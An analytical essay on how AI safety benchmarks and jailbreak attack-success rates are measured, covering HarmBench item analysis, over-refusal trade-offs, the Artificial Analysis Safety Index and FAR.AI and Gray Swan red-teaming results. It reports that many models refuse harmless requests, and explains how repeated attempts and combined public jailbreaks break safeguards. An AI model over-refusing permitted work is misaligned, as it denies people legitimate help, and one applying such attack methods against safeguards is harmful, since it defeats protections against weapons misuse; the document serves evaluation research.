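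*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports an October audit of HELM Safety. The audit examined whether the benchmark's scores measure harmful refusal, the paper's term for a model's tendency to decline dangerous or rule-breaking requests. Among the meanings of "safety", this tendency seemed a good candidate for a single measurable attribute because developers deliberately train models to have it. The audit follows Borsboom and colleagues' condition that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it.

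### Three saturated benchmarks

Four of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety contain requests for harmful help in some form. According to AIMS, a Stanford database of AI tests, SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, and Anthropic Red Team has 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The other two are HarmBench and the harmful half of XSTest, which also contains harmless requests.

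On all of these benchmarks except HarmBench, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item. A benchmark this saturated may still identify weak models, but it can't separate strong ones, because the difference between 97% and 99% on 100 requests is two replies. HarmBench had an average pass rate of 0.67, so it was the only one that Stewart and colleagues could analyse item by item.

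Saturation also changes what the overall HELM Safety average means. If scores on three of the five benchmarks barely vary among strong models, their ranking depends mostly on the other two, HarmBench and BBQ. BBQ is a bias test, and Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy scores correlate with reasoning ability. A model could therefore move up a safety leaderboard partly by getting better at reading comprehension.

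### How item response theory works

Stewart and colleagues could use 398 of HarmBench's 400 requests, with results from 81 models. Of these, 199 are "standard" items, which are direct requests for harmful help, and 99 are "contextual" items, which put the request inside a longer scenario. The other 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The usual score is the share of items a model passes. That share can't show whether the items measure the same thing. If a model refuses some requests and answers others, the ones it answered may simply be harder to recognise as harmful, or they may depend on a different trait altogether. Item response theory, which education researchers developed for exams, separates these two explanations by estimating the properties of each item along with those of each test-taker. In its common two-parameter form:

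probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models on either side of that difficulty. A model whose θ equals an item's b has a 50% chance of passing it.

Suppose an easy item has b = −1 and a = 1, and a hard item has b = 1 and a = 2. A model with θ = 0 passes the hard item with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^2), or 12%.

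| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = 0 | 73% | 12% |
| Model with θ = 1.5 | 92% | 73% |

The hard item separates the two models by 61 percentage points and the easy one by only 19, so a tester with time for one item should use the hard one. In practice, researchers work backwards from a table of passes and failures to the values of θ, a and b that best explain it.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Software picked items one at a time based on the model's earlier replies, and for several of the benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate the full score. That cuts the cost of testing by 97% to 99%, but the short test has the same faults as the benchmark whose score it reproduces.

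The theory can also identify suspicious results, such as a model failing easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be especially cautious on only some items, and a check for implausible patterns caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that is extra cautious on every item doesn't produce such a pattern, so detecting it requires comparing its results with its earlier ones.

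### One trait or three

If harmful refusal is a single attribute, one θ per model should be enough to explain the HarmBench results. Stewart and colleagues compared this single-θ version with one that gives each model separate θs for standard, contextual and copyright items. They fitted each version to 80% of the results, used it to predict the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits.

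They compared the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the version gave to what happened. A version that predicted a 73% chance of a pass gets a penalty of 0.31 if the model passed and 1.31 if it failed. A lower log-loss is better. The last column below converts each log-loss back into a typical value of p.

| Items | Version | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
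|---|---|---|---|
| All 398 | One trait (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| All 398 | Three traits, by type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| All 398 | Seven traits, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |
| Without copyright | One trait | 0.293 | 75% |
| Without copyright | Two traits | 0.278 | 76% |

The three-trait version predicted better than the one-trait version in all five splits. The seven-trait version, which uses HarmBench's own subject categories, such as cybercrime and harassment, did hardly any better than the three-trait version. The results show that one trait is too few but don't establish the right number.

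The copyright trait is the most distinct. It correlates at only 0.451 with the standard trait and 0.603 with the contextual trait, while those two correlate with each other at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues argue that this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that has not memorised a novel will pass an item that asks for the novel's first chapter, whether or not it refuses.

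This can make very different models look alike. Suppose one model passes 95% of the standard and contextual items but only 20% of the copyright items, while another passes 75% and 80%. Both score 76% overall. A publisher would want the second model, and almost anyone worried about weapons or cybercrime would want the first.

Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items from HarmBench to test whether the rest measured one attribute. Two traits still predicted better than one in every split, but the improvement was only 0.015, compared with 0.064 on the full set, and they don't claim that this establishes two distinct attributes.

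Another reason for caution about the smaller gap is that it relies on the two-parameter formula, which fitted the full set of items poorly. On those items, the one-trait version had a log-loss of 0.470, much worse than the 0.330 of a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. The two-parameter version includes the simpler one as a special case, so it should fit the data used for fitting at least as well. It fitted those data worse too, so the software probably missed the best solution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a related problem that arose when they split their models into two halves. The HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other, until added statistical constraints raised the figure to 76%.

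The main result doesn't depend on the two-parameter formula, because three traits have a similar advantage over one in the simplest versions (0.263 against 0.330). So there is good evidence that HarmBench mixes refusal with memorisation of copyrighted text, and weaker evidence that refusing a blunt request and refusing a disguised one are separate traits.

### Items that treat developers differently

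In their other test, Stewart and colleagues check whether models with the same θ are equally likely to pass an item, whichever company built them. They should be if the item measures only harmful refusal. If they are not, the item shows what psychometricians call differential item functioning. Exam boards use the same idea to find questions that are harder for one group of pupils than for equally able pupils from another group.

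The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. It sorted them into three bands by their estimated θ and compared only models in the same band. Suppose six of eight OpenAI models and one of four Anthropic models in the middle band pass an item. The odds of passing are 6 to 2 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 3 ÷ (1/3) = 9. The test combines the results from the three bands into one ratio per item. To decide how extreme a ratio had to be for an item to be flagged, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference. They set the threshold so that at least one item was flagged in only 5% of these sets.

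With a single score (θ) per model, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the threshold. Matching models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items reduced that number to one. This is consistent with the single score combining different behaviours. Two models can have the same score because one is better at withholding copyrighted text and the other at refusing disguised requests. They will then differ on individual items even though neither developer has done anything unusual with those items.

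A gap in average scores between two groups of models is not enough for the test to flag an item. Models available only through their developers passed 78% of the items on average and models with downloadable weights passed 51%, yet the test flagged no items in that comparison. The groups differed in their overall level of refusal, but once the researchers matched models on that level, the two groups performed similarly on individual items.

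The fall from 13 items to one is less conclusive than it looks. Stewart and colleagues estimated the separate traits from the same items they were testing, so the estimate of θ could hide a real difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in one area. When they matched models by subject instead, two cybercrime items remained above the threshold.

The audit also has limits that affect both tests. The 81 models are not independent of one another, because models from one company share much of their training, and some entries are the same model with different settings. Two language models judged every reply, so the scores include their mistakes. A reply passed only if both judges gave it the top grade on a five-point scale. A reply that got the top grade from one judge and the next grade down from the other therefore failed, the same as a full set of instructions for making a weapon.

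The findings also apply only to HELM Safety's version of HarmBench. According to AIMS's *HarmBench* entry, HELM sends the requests unaltered, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to them and uses a different judge. A high score on HELM is therefore little evidence of resistance to repeated attack. AIMS also lists HarmBench as saturated. That may be premature for the whole pool of models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already passed 87% and 89% of the items on average, even with the strict pass mark.

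### Strictness and excessive refusal

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for a common trait, but across benchmarks instead of within one. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmark scores a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model judges it |
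| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A specialised scoring model rates it |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Software looks for set phrases |

Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. The factors match the scoring methods exactly, so they may reflect how the benchmarks score replies as much as they reflect three traits of the models. This would fit Desai and colleagues' finding that benchmarks with the same format tend to rank models similarly. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, but both rely on language models as judges, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears that they measure the same trait.

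The most important result is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,318 harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Scores on it correlate with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at between −0.67 and −0.77. A high HarmBench score may therefore mean that a model recognises harm well, or only that it refuses readily.

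People who use refusal scores usually want to measure how well a model recognises harm, but a score can also rise because the model refuses more readily. Similarly, an airport scanner can catch more weapons because it has a better image or because someone has turned up the sensitivity, which also stops more passengers with belt buckles. A score that counts only refusals of harmful requests doesn't show which change occurred. HELM Safety does use XSTest, which, according to AIMS's *XSTest* entry, pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, but AIMS lists that benchmark as saturated as well.

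Existing models tend to show this trade-off, but it is not inevitable. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the example replies that developers use to teach models to be safe, which typically contain a refusal and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Models trained on the explanation alone refused fewer harmless requests. They showed no consistent loss of safety on four benchmarks of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

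A refusal rate can also understate a model's safety, because a safe reply need not be a refusal. Someone who asks for a cruel joke about a colleague might get a gentle one, and someone who asks about a lethal dose might get a helpline number. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used one judge to label replies as harmful or safe and another to label them as compliance or refusal. Compliance was generally more common than harm, so some replies complied without being harmful, and a strict refusal rate counts those as failures. The two measures agreed better for larger models, possibly because small models give muddled answers that are hard to judge.

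### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A new index tries to deal with excessive refusal directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines five evaluations:

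- FORTRESS-AA
- CyberSecEval-AA
- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which the company built itself to test whether refusals survive common methods of attack

The first of these comes from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the data company Scale AI. Experts wrote its 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own rubric of four to seven questions, which is better than asking a judge whether a reply seems harmful in general. According to Scale Labs, each prompt also has a harmless counterpart. This makes it much harder to score well by refusing everything on a given subject.

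The Safety Index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones in what Artificial Analysis calls a "refusal-weighted mean". The company gives refusals more weight because of how serious the harms are. One simple version of such a mean would be:

score = w × share of harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × share of harmless requests answered

where w is more than half. An example with invented models and weights shows how much depends on w:

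| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score if w = 70% | Score if w = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 60% | 86.6 | 90.4 |
| Lenient | 85% | 95% | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 70.0 | 80.0 |

The lenient model leads when w is 70% and the strict one leads when it is 80%; they switch at about 73%. The right value of w depends on how many unhelpful refusals someone would accept to prevent one harmful answer, so a hospital and a company that runs a public chatbot could reasonably choose different values. The useless model in the last row also scores surprisingly well, as it can under any simple average, so the two rates are worth reading separately. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate by itself.

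The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including help with cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company says the index omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. The company has listed malicious use of tools and non-consensual sexual imagery for future versions.

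This is a sensible choice for reliability, since judges will agree more often about nerve gas than about political bias. But it leaves out the problem the company uses to introduce the index. The launch article begins with recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing their goals. The danger in those cases came from how the model carried out its task, which refusal rates don't measure.

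The index's name suggests that it measures safety, but its stated scope is how well a model handles requests for a few kinds of severe harm. Under Michael Kane's approach to validity, researchers should assess the claim that the developers make. The design supports this narrower claim fairly well because the harms are specific, the harmless requests guard against excessive refusal, and some of the tests are adversarial. It would be unfair to fault the index for not measuring bias when its developers say it doesn't.

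But most people who see a ranking won't read the article that explains it. The company says it wants to help decision-makers choose models, and someone comparing several of them will see a column headed "Safety Index". Many will therefore take the number as a measure of safety. A more specific name, such as "harmful request index", would have been easy to adopt and would have prevented most of the misunderstanding.

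The index also doesn't test the same thing for every model. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters that block dangerous requests or replies. It runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers without filters. The company says it does this to simulate a motivated attacker, who can't remove the filters from a closed service but wouldn't add any to a downloaded model.

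That is a reasonable comparison of how easily an attacker could get help from each model. It may even overstate the safety of the open models, because an attacker could also retrain one to stop refusing. But it is a poor comparison for a business choosing a model, the other purpose the company mentions. A bank that runs an open model would probably add a filter, so the index would underestimate the safety of the bank's system. A ten-point gap between a closed and an open model might come entirely from the closed model's filter. A simple solution is to list a model both with and without its filter, as HELM Safety's leaderboard does for two of IBM's Granite models and IBM's Guardian filter, so readers can see the filter's effect.

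### Whether safety scores follow general capability

A safety score can also fail by measuring a model's capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes this its main criticism of safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. For example, if a developer trains a larger model and its truthfulness score rises, the developer can announce progress on safety without having worked on it.

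Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They used principal components analysis to reduce the 12 benchmarks to a single capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and they treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

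| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't | Bias | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with three types of jailbreak | Resistance to attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
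| Sycophancy test | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. They also found that the result could depend on the formula used. One example is calibration, which COMPL-AI used as a stand-in for interpretability. The Brier score, a common formula that rewards both correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.955. A formula that measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.20.

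The criticism applied least to refusal. None of the three HarmBench correlations with capability was positive, so more capable models were not better at resisting jailbreaks. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, and two of the three don't. Those two are evidence against a strong positive link with capability, but they don't establish that more capable models did worse.

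Ren and colleagues thought that the weapons benchmark, WMDP, was not prone to safetywashing because its score gets worse as models improve. They are right that nobody can raise the score by training a larger model. But a correlation of −0.88 with capability is as strong as one of 0.88, so the negative sign doesn't show that the benchmark measures something distinct from capability. For this reason, Desai and colleagues ignore the sign when they check whether a benchmark measures the wrong concept. The correlation is hardly a flaw in WMDP, because the benchmark is meant to test for a dangerous kind of knowledge.

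A defender of the other benchmarks could say that capable models really are more truthful, so a truthfulness score should rise with capability. That supports using the score to judge whether a particular model can be trusted to avoid common errors. It doesn't support citing the score as evidence of a developer's safety work, because the score would probably have risen anyway. Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with this second use. They add that greater capability makes misuse more dangerous, so a higher truthfulness score doesn't mean that the overall risk has fallen. Their correlations don't show that capability causes the higher scores, however. The companies that train the largest models often have the largest safety teams, which could produce a correlation even if capability had no effect.

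The models in the 2024 study are now old, and the most capable one in its published sample was Mixtral 8x22B. Later results suggest that the link depends heavily on the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit from July 2026, compared capability with scores on a test of misaligned behaviour. The correlation was a moderate −0.45 among the original 21 models, but 0.07 among 19 newer ones and −0.16 among all 40.

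The July audit also found that a jailbreak test can be too easy to reveal any relationship with capability. In one version, 11 of the 22 models refused every request. When the researchers averaged the results over three published jailbreak templates, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation with capability was only 0.08. The developer mattered much more. After the researchers adjusted for capability, differences between companies accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the misalignment ranking and more than half in the jailbreak ranking. This is encouraging for refusal tests, because they ought to detect a company's training choices.

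Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety evaluation report its correlation with capability. Artificial Analysis has done something close to this by plotting its Safety Index and the refusal rate, in separate charts, against its measure of intelligence. If refusals rose with intelligence but the index didn't, the more capable models would be refusing more harmless requests as well. However, the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones and are also the only ones that Artificial Analysis tests with filters. The filters alone could therefore cause an upward slope across all the models, so it is fairer to compare open models with each other, or closed models with each other.

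## Attack success rates as a measure of how well safeguards hold

Two models can refuse plain requests equally well and still differ greatly once someone tries to get around their safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four leading models on 360 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, sending each request ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with only one of the 360. The researchers then tried 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreaks on both models. Eighteen worked reliably on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none did on GPT-5.6 Sol.

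A refusal rate for plain requests can't show this difference. Evaluators therefore attack the model and report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that make it break its rules. A lower rate is supposed to mean stronger safeguards.

### What two rates must have in common

A reader can compare two attack success rates as measures of safeguards only if four things match:

- the harmful requests
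- the attacker's effort, in skill, time and money
- the number of attempts at each request
- the person or software that decides whether an attempt succeeded

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack success rates are often invalid. An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and two rates can both be accurate while estimating different probabilities. The researchers liken this to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one.

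One of their examples is a study that tested two jailbreaking methods on the same model, Llama 2 13B. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the new method got 392 replies to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the older method got only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, a request has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. The new method may still be better, but a fair test would also have picked the older method's best reply out of 392.

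Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the model set to vary its replies widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges, but it suggests that much of a sophisticated attack's high success rate may come from the number of attempts.

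The choice of requests matters just as much. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study also reported success rates above 80% on political requests as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks succeed less often on unambiguously harmful questions than on several older test sets. A developer could therefore lower its published rate by switching to more extreme requests, without changing the model.

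FAR.AI's test shows how much the attacker's skill matters. In addition to the 1,000 random combinations of jailbreaks, the test included 500 that an experienced tester built from the same components. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations worked reliably, compared with 46% of the tester's.

### Fifty attempts at 1.4%

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. It covers chemical and biological misuse of 54 models. In November 2026, the rate for chemical misuse was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

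Both figures look low, but an attacker need not stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a single attempt is four times as likely to break Gemini 4 Neon as GPT-6.2 Astra, but 200 attempts are almost equally likely to break either model.

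The attempts are not independent, though. A one-attempt rate is an average over requests and attacks, and some are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose two models have the same one-attempt rate of 2%. On the first, every request has a 2% chance of success each time, so 50 attempts per request will succeed at least once on 64% of requests. On the second, 4% of requests succeed half the time and the rest never do, so 50 attempts per request will succeed on only 4%. When chances vary like this and stay fixed, the formula overestimates how many requests will succeed with repeated attempts.

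Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect when they repeated part of the study behind the 89% figure with 49 settings of the model. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% for most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied considerably. That share was higher at settings that spread the chance of success over more requests.

Success also appears to be uneven in Gray Swan's public competitions, where people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In one published set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. They made about 1,260 attempts each on average, and a person making that many independent attempts with a 2.8% chance of success each time would almost certainly succeed at least once. Yet only 1,179 people broke any model, averaging 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up early,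 since a person who made only ten attempts at that rate would fail every time in about three-quarters of cases. But skill and the reuse of attacks that had already worked probably explain much of the difference.

Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than the formula predicts, while those whose accounts the provider suspends after a few suspicious messages succeed less often. So 51% and 95% aren't forecasts for the two models, but they illustrate why a success rate of 1.4% is little reassurance against a persistent attacker.

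The one-attempt rate is more useful for estimating casual misuse. If 10,000 people each make one attempt like those in the test, the expected number of successes is 140 at a rate of 1.4% and 570 at 5.7%, whether or not the attempts are independent. For a determined group, the amount of work needed to find a reusable jailbreak is more informative.

### Effort in dollars and in hours

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard estimates that work in dollars. Its researchers call a jailbreak "universal" if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They tried these on 24 more requests, again requiring half to succeed, and ran only the ones that passed on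 all 72.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, reports that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. An attacker who used FAR.AI's tools and picked combinations at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and over $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

The $58 is what the researchers spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found none for the other two models, so they based the $14,000 on a statistical rule: if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/n. For 1,000 random combinations, that means fewer than one in 333 would work, and the researchers estimated what it would cost to search that long. The true cost could be far higher, or there might be no universal jailbreak to find. The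 same limit of $14,200 appears wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

The size of the gap also depends on the hypothetical attacker's method. Timm and colleagues calculated the cost for an attacker who first screens combinations cheaply and for one who tests each combination fully. Both calculations account for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other.

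| Calculation | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent ÷ jailbreaks found, all domains | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 |
| Attacker who screens first, by domain | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | over $14,200 |
| Attacker who tests everything fully, by domain | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | over $14,200 |

The second and third rows leave out biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search found no universal jailbreak. The ranking of models deserves more trust than any of the prices, because the models keep the same order throughout. But for the attacker in the last row, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is only known to be at least fifteen- to twentyfold. The order of the domains also changes. In the launch statement, cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24, but in the other two calculations it is the most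 expensive.

The launch statement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this. It counts a jailbreak even if it is universal in only one domain, and neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports how many hours it takes to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that AISI's experts took 40 times as long to break the second model's safeguards against biological misuse. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

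Expert time is probably the most realistic of these measures for a skilled attacker, because experts adapt to what they see. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they cost too much to run at this scale. But expert time is hard to reproduce because it depends on who the experts are, what they learned from earlier models, and luck. The ratio between two break times is also sensitive to the shorter one. If a first break took ten minutes but would have taken another team 20, the 40-fold improvement would be 20-fold.

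A report that experts found no jailbreak means little unless it also states how many hours they spent looking. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. Finding no jailbreak in a few days is weaker evidence that safeguards hold than finding none in a month.

### Whether the rankings agree

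The tracker and the leaderboard both rank OpenAI above Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's July test, and GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's November results. In both, the difference was smaller in biology than in chemistry. Gray Swan's attack success rates in biology were 2.9% and 6.2%, about a twofold gap, compared with a fourfold gap in chemistry. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

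This is modest convergent evidence, since the two tests used different attacks and measured different quantities. But they covered different generations of models, so it is mainly evidence that OpenAI's safeguards have been stronger than Google's for some time. Testing whether the methods agree would require running both on the same models in the same month. AISI's comparison of two models adds little, although it did find that protection varies between companies.

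AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, while FAR.AI found none in two models. The models were different, but both results could be true even of the same ones, because FAR.AI searched a fixed set of public techniques at low cost and AISI's experts could keep trying new ones. FAR.AI acknowledges the limits of its search when it calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

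In FAR.AI's published tests, Claude Fable 5's filters blocked all 360 plain requests before the model could reply, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked nearly all those about biology and hardly any of the others. These tests contain only harmful requests, so they don't show how often either system would refuse harmless ones.

### When the judge is wrong

The language models that judge attacks make two kinds of error. They miss real successes, and they count harmless replies as successes. The expected result is

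observed rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look less safe. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's replies. The published figures imply that on system A the judge correctly identifies 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives an observed success rate of 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%. On system B it identifies 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives an observed rate of 60%, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

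If evaluators know the judge's error rates for each system, they can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of successes caught − false-positive rate)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B it also gives 0.5. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model, so readers usually can't do this calculation.

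To check its judge, FAR.AI had members of its team label 600 replies and then, without seeing the earlier verdicts, recheck the 84 where they and the judge had disagreed. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake, so the real error rates may be somewhat higher.

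Missing a quarter of successes matters when a jailbreak must work on 75% of requests to count. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, and FAR.AI would not count it. In biology the judge missed a third of successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with about 48 successes, short of the 54 it needs. The judge clearly doesn't miss that many for every jailbreak, since FAR.AI counted ten of the expert's combinations as universal in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. Even so, the judge's misses make it less reassuring that random search produced no universal jailbreaks in biology.

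Timm and colleagues say that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. The judge's miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were indeed similar, at 25% and 23%. The team couldn't calculate a rate for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models because the 200 replies it checked from their earlier versions contained no successful attacks. But finding none also makes it unlikely that the judge missed many, so the gap between the strongest and weakest models is almost certainly real.

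False positives are the bigger problem when the true rate is very low. A judge that wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks would give a perfectly secure model an attack success rate of 2.3%, more than the 1.4% Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's judge must therefore make fewer such errors than FAR.AI's, at least on that model. But GPT-6.2 Sol's chemical rate is 2.3%, and a one-percentage-point difference in the judge's false positive rate would be enough to produce the gap between the two models.

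### From a broken safeguard to harm

A successful attack can cause harm only if the model's answer is correct, tells the attacker something they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and is one they can act on. FAR.AI's labellers checked that answers were relevant and specific, and that answers to technical requests would give an expert something concrete to assess. But the labellers were not weapons experts, and the researchers say they did not directly assess accuracy or how much the answers would help.

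Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, an effect called the "jailbreak tax", so an attack might count as a success even though the detailed instructions it produces are useless. Timm and colleagues cite recent work showing that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it for safety. That seems right for the leading models, but it makes attack success rates harder to compare between strong and weak models. A model with a 6% attack success rate and little knowledge of chemistry may be less dangerous than one with a 1.4% rate and extensive knowledge of it.

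The requests also differ in how much harm an answer could do. FAR.AI paid experts to review 180 of its 360 requests, with two experts rating each. The experts largely agreed about biology, nuclear materials and cyberattacks, but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may have industrial uses. All four models classified almost every request as harmful. This shows that the safeguards should have blocked the requests, but it doesn't show that the answers would help anyone build a weapon.

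An attack success rate is best treated as a measure of whether safeguards hold. Estimating the probability of harm from it also requires evidence about attackers and the information the model can provide.

### Private requests and shared attacks

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data, which is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law. Publishing working jailbreaks would also help attackers. FAR.AI redacted its public report for this reason and gave the full version to the developers.

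The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check private requests. Chouldechova and colleagues discovered the question about dating apps only because that study's requests were public. With a private test, readers have to trust the evaluator, and Gray Swan has a commercial interest. It advertises private red teaming and safety training to the kind of companies it ranks in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. That is a good reason to let an independent reviewer inspect a sample of the requests and the judge's decisions, though it doesn't show that Gray Swan's results are biased.

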